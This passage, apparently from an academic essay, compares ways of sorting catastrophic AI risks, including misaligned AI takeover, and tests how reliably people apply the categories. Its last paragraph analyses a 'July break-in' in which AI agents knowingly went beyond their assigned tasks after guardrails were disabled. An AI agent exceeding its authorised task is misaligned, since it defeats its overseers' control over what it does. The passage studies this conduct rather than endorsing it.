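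Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the disjunctive argument against racing to build human-level AI. They describe several of their five catastrophic risks as independent and infer that this raises the chance of some catastrophe. They add that aligning AI would remove only one of the five, takeover by a misaligned system. In a footnote, they acknowledge that some of the risks may be anti-correlated. For example, learning that a takeover by misaligned AI is unrealistic may increase the probability that people misuse AI to dominate others.

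Suppose, for illustration, that there is an even chance that advanced AI will obey its makers. If it doesn't, there is a 10 percent chance that it takes over. If it does, there is a 10 percent chance that somebody uses it to seize power permanently. Each route then has a probability of 5 percent, for a total of 10 percent. If researchers make certain that AI obeys, the takeover risk disappears, but the risk of a permanent seizure of power rises to 10 percent, so the total stays the same. This supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view that alignment alone isn't enough, but it also shows that their five risks are not all independent.

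### One axis or several

Sorting by a single axis with exclusive categories is best for adding up probabilities, because each event is counted once. It also suits a law, since a court needs one answer about whether a duty applies. Both uses require categories that people apply consistently, which favors sorting by outcome or by clearly defined actors over sorting by intent. California's threshold of deaths or damage is crude, but two people applying it to the same incident will usually agree.

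Sorting by several axes describes each risk more fully than sorting by one. The repository's three questions, with three answers each, allow 27 combinations. Harm that humans cause intentionally after deployment makes up 18 percent of the entries, and harm that AI causes unintentionally after deployment makes up 14 percent. Seven combinations contain less than 2 percent each. A nearly empty category can show what authors have neglected, as the July break-in suggests, or it can just be an unlikely combination.

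Sorting by three questions at once is less reliable than sorting by one. If two people agree 80 percent of the time on each question, and their disagreements are independent across questions, they agree on all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51 percent). Slattery and colleagues had one reviewer classify each entry, with team discussion where needed, so nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have chosen differently.

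Critch and Russell's tree asks up to five yes-or-no questions and stops at the first "no", so it produces six types instead of the 32 possible combinations of answers. This makes the result easier to use but loses information. For example, a case that stops at the first question goes under diffuse responsibility whether or not any of the many parties expected harm.

Overlap between pathways can be an advantage when choosing safeguards. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) proposes going through lists of dangerous pathways, including Yampolskiy's, and finding methods to block each one. Because the pathways overlap, some methods come up repeatedly, which the paper treats as useful redundancy.

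Besides several axes, incident records need a separate entry for each party, because much of the disagreement in the four cases was about whose conduct to classify. In the July break-in, the agents knowingly went beyond their tasks. OpenAI accidentally let them communicate but deliberately turned off the guardrails. The benchmark's developers unintentionally included impossible tasks. With separate entries, people could agree on what happened even if they disagreed about which party was mainly responsible. Each entry also suggests its own remedy: different training for the agents, stricter isolation at OpenAI, and a check that every task has a solution.
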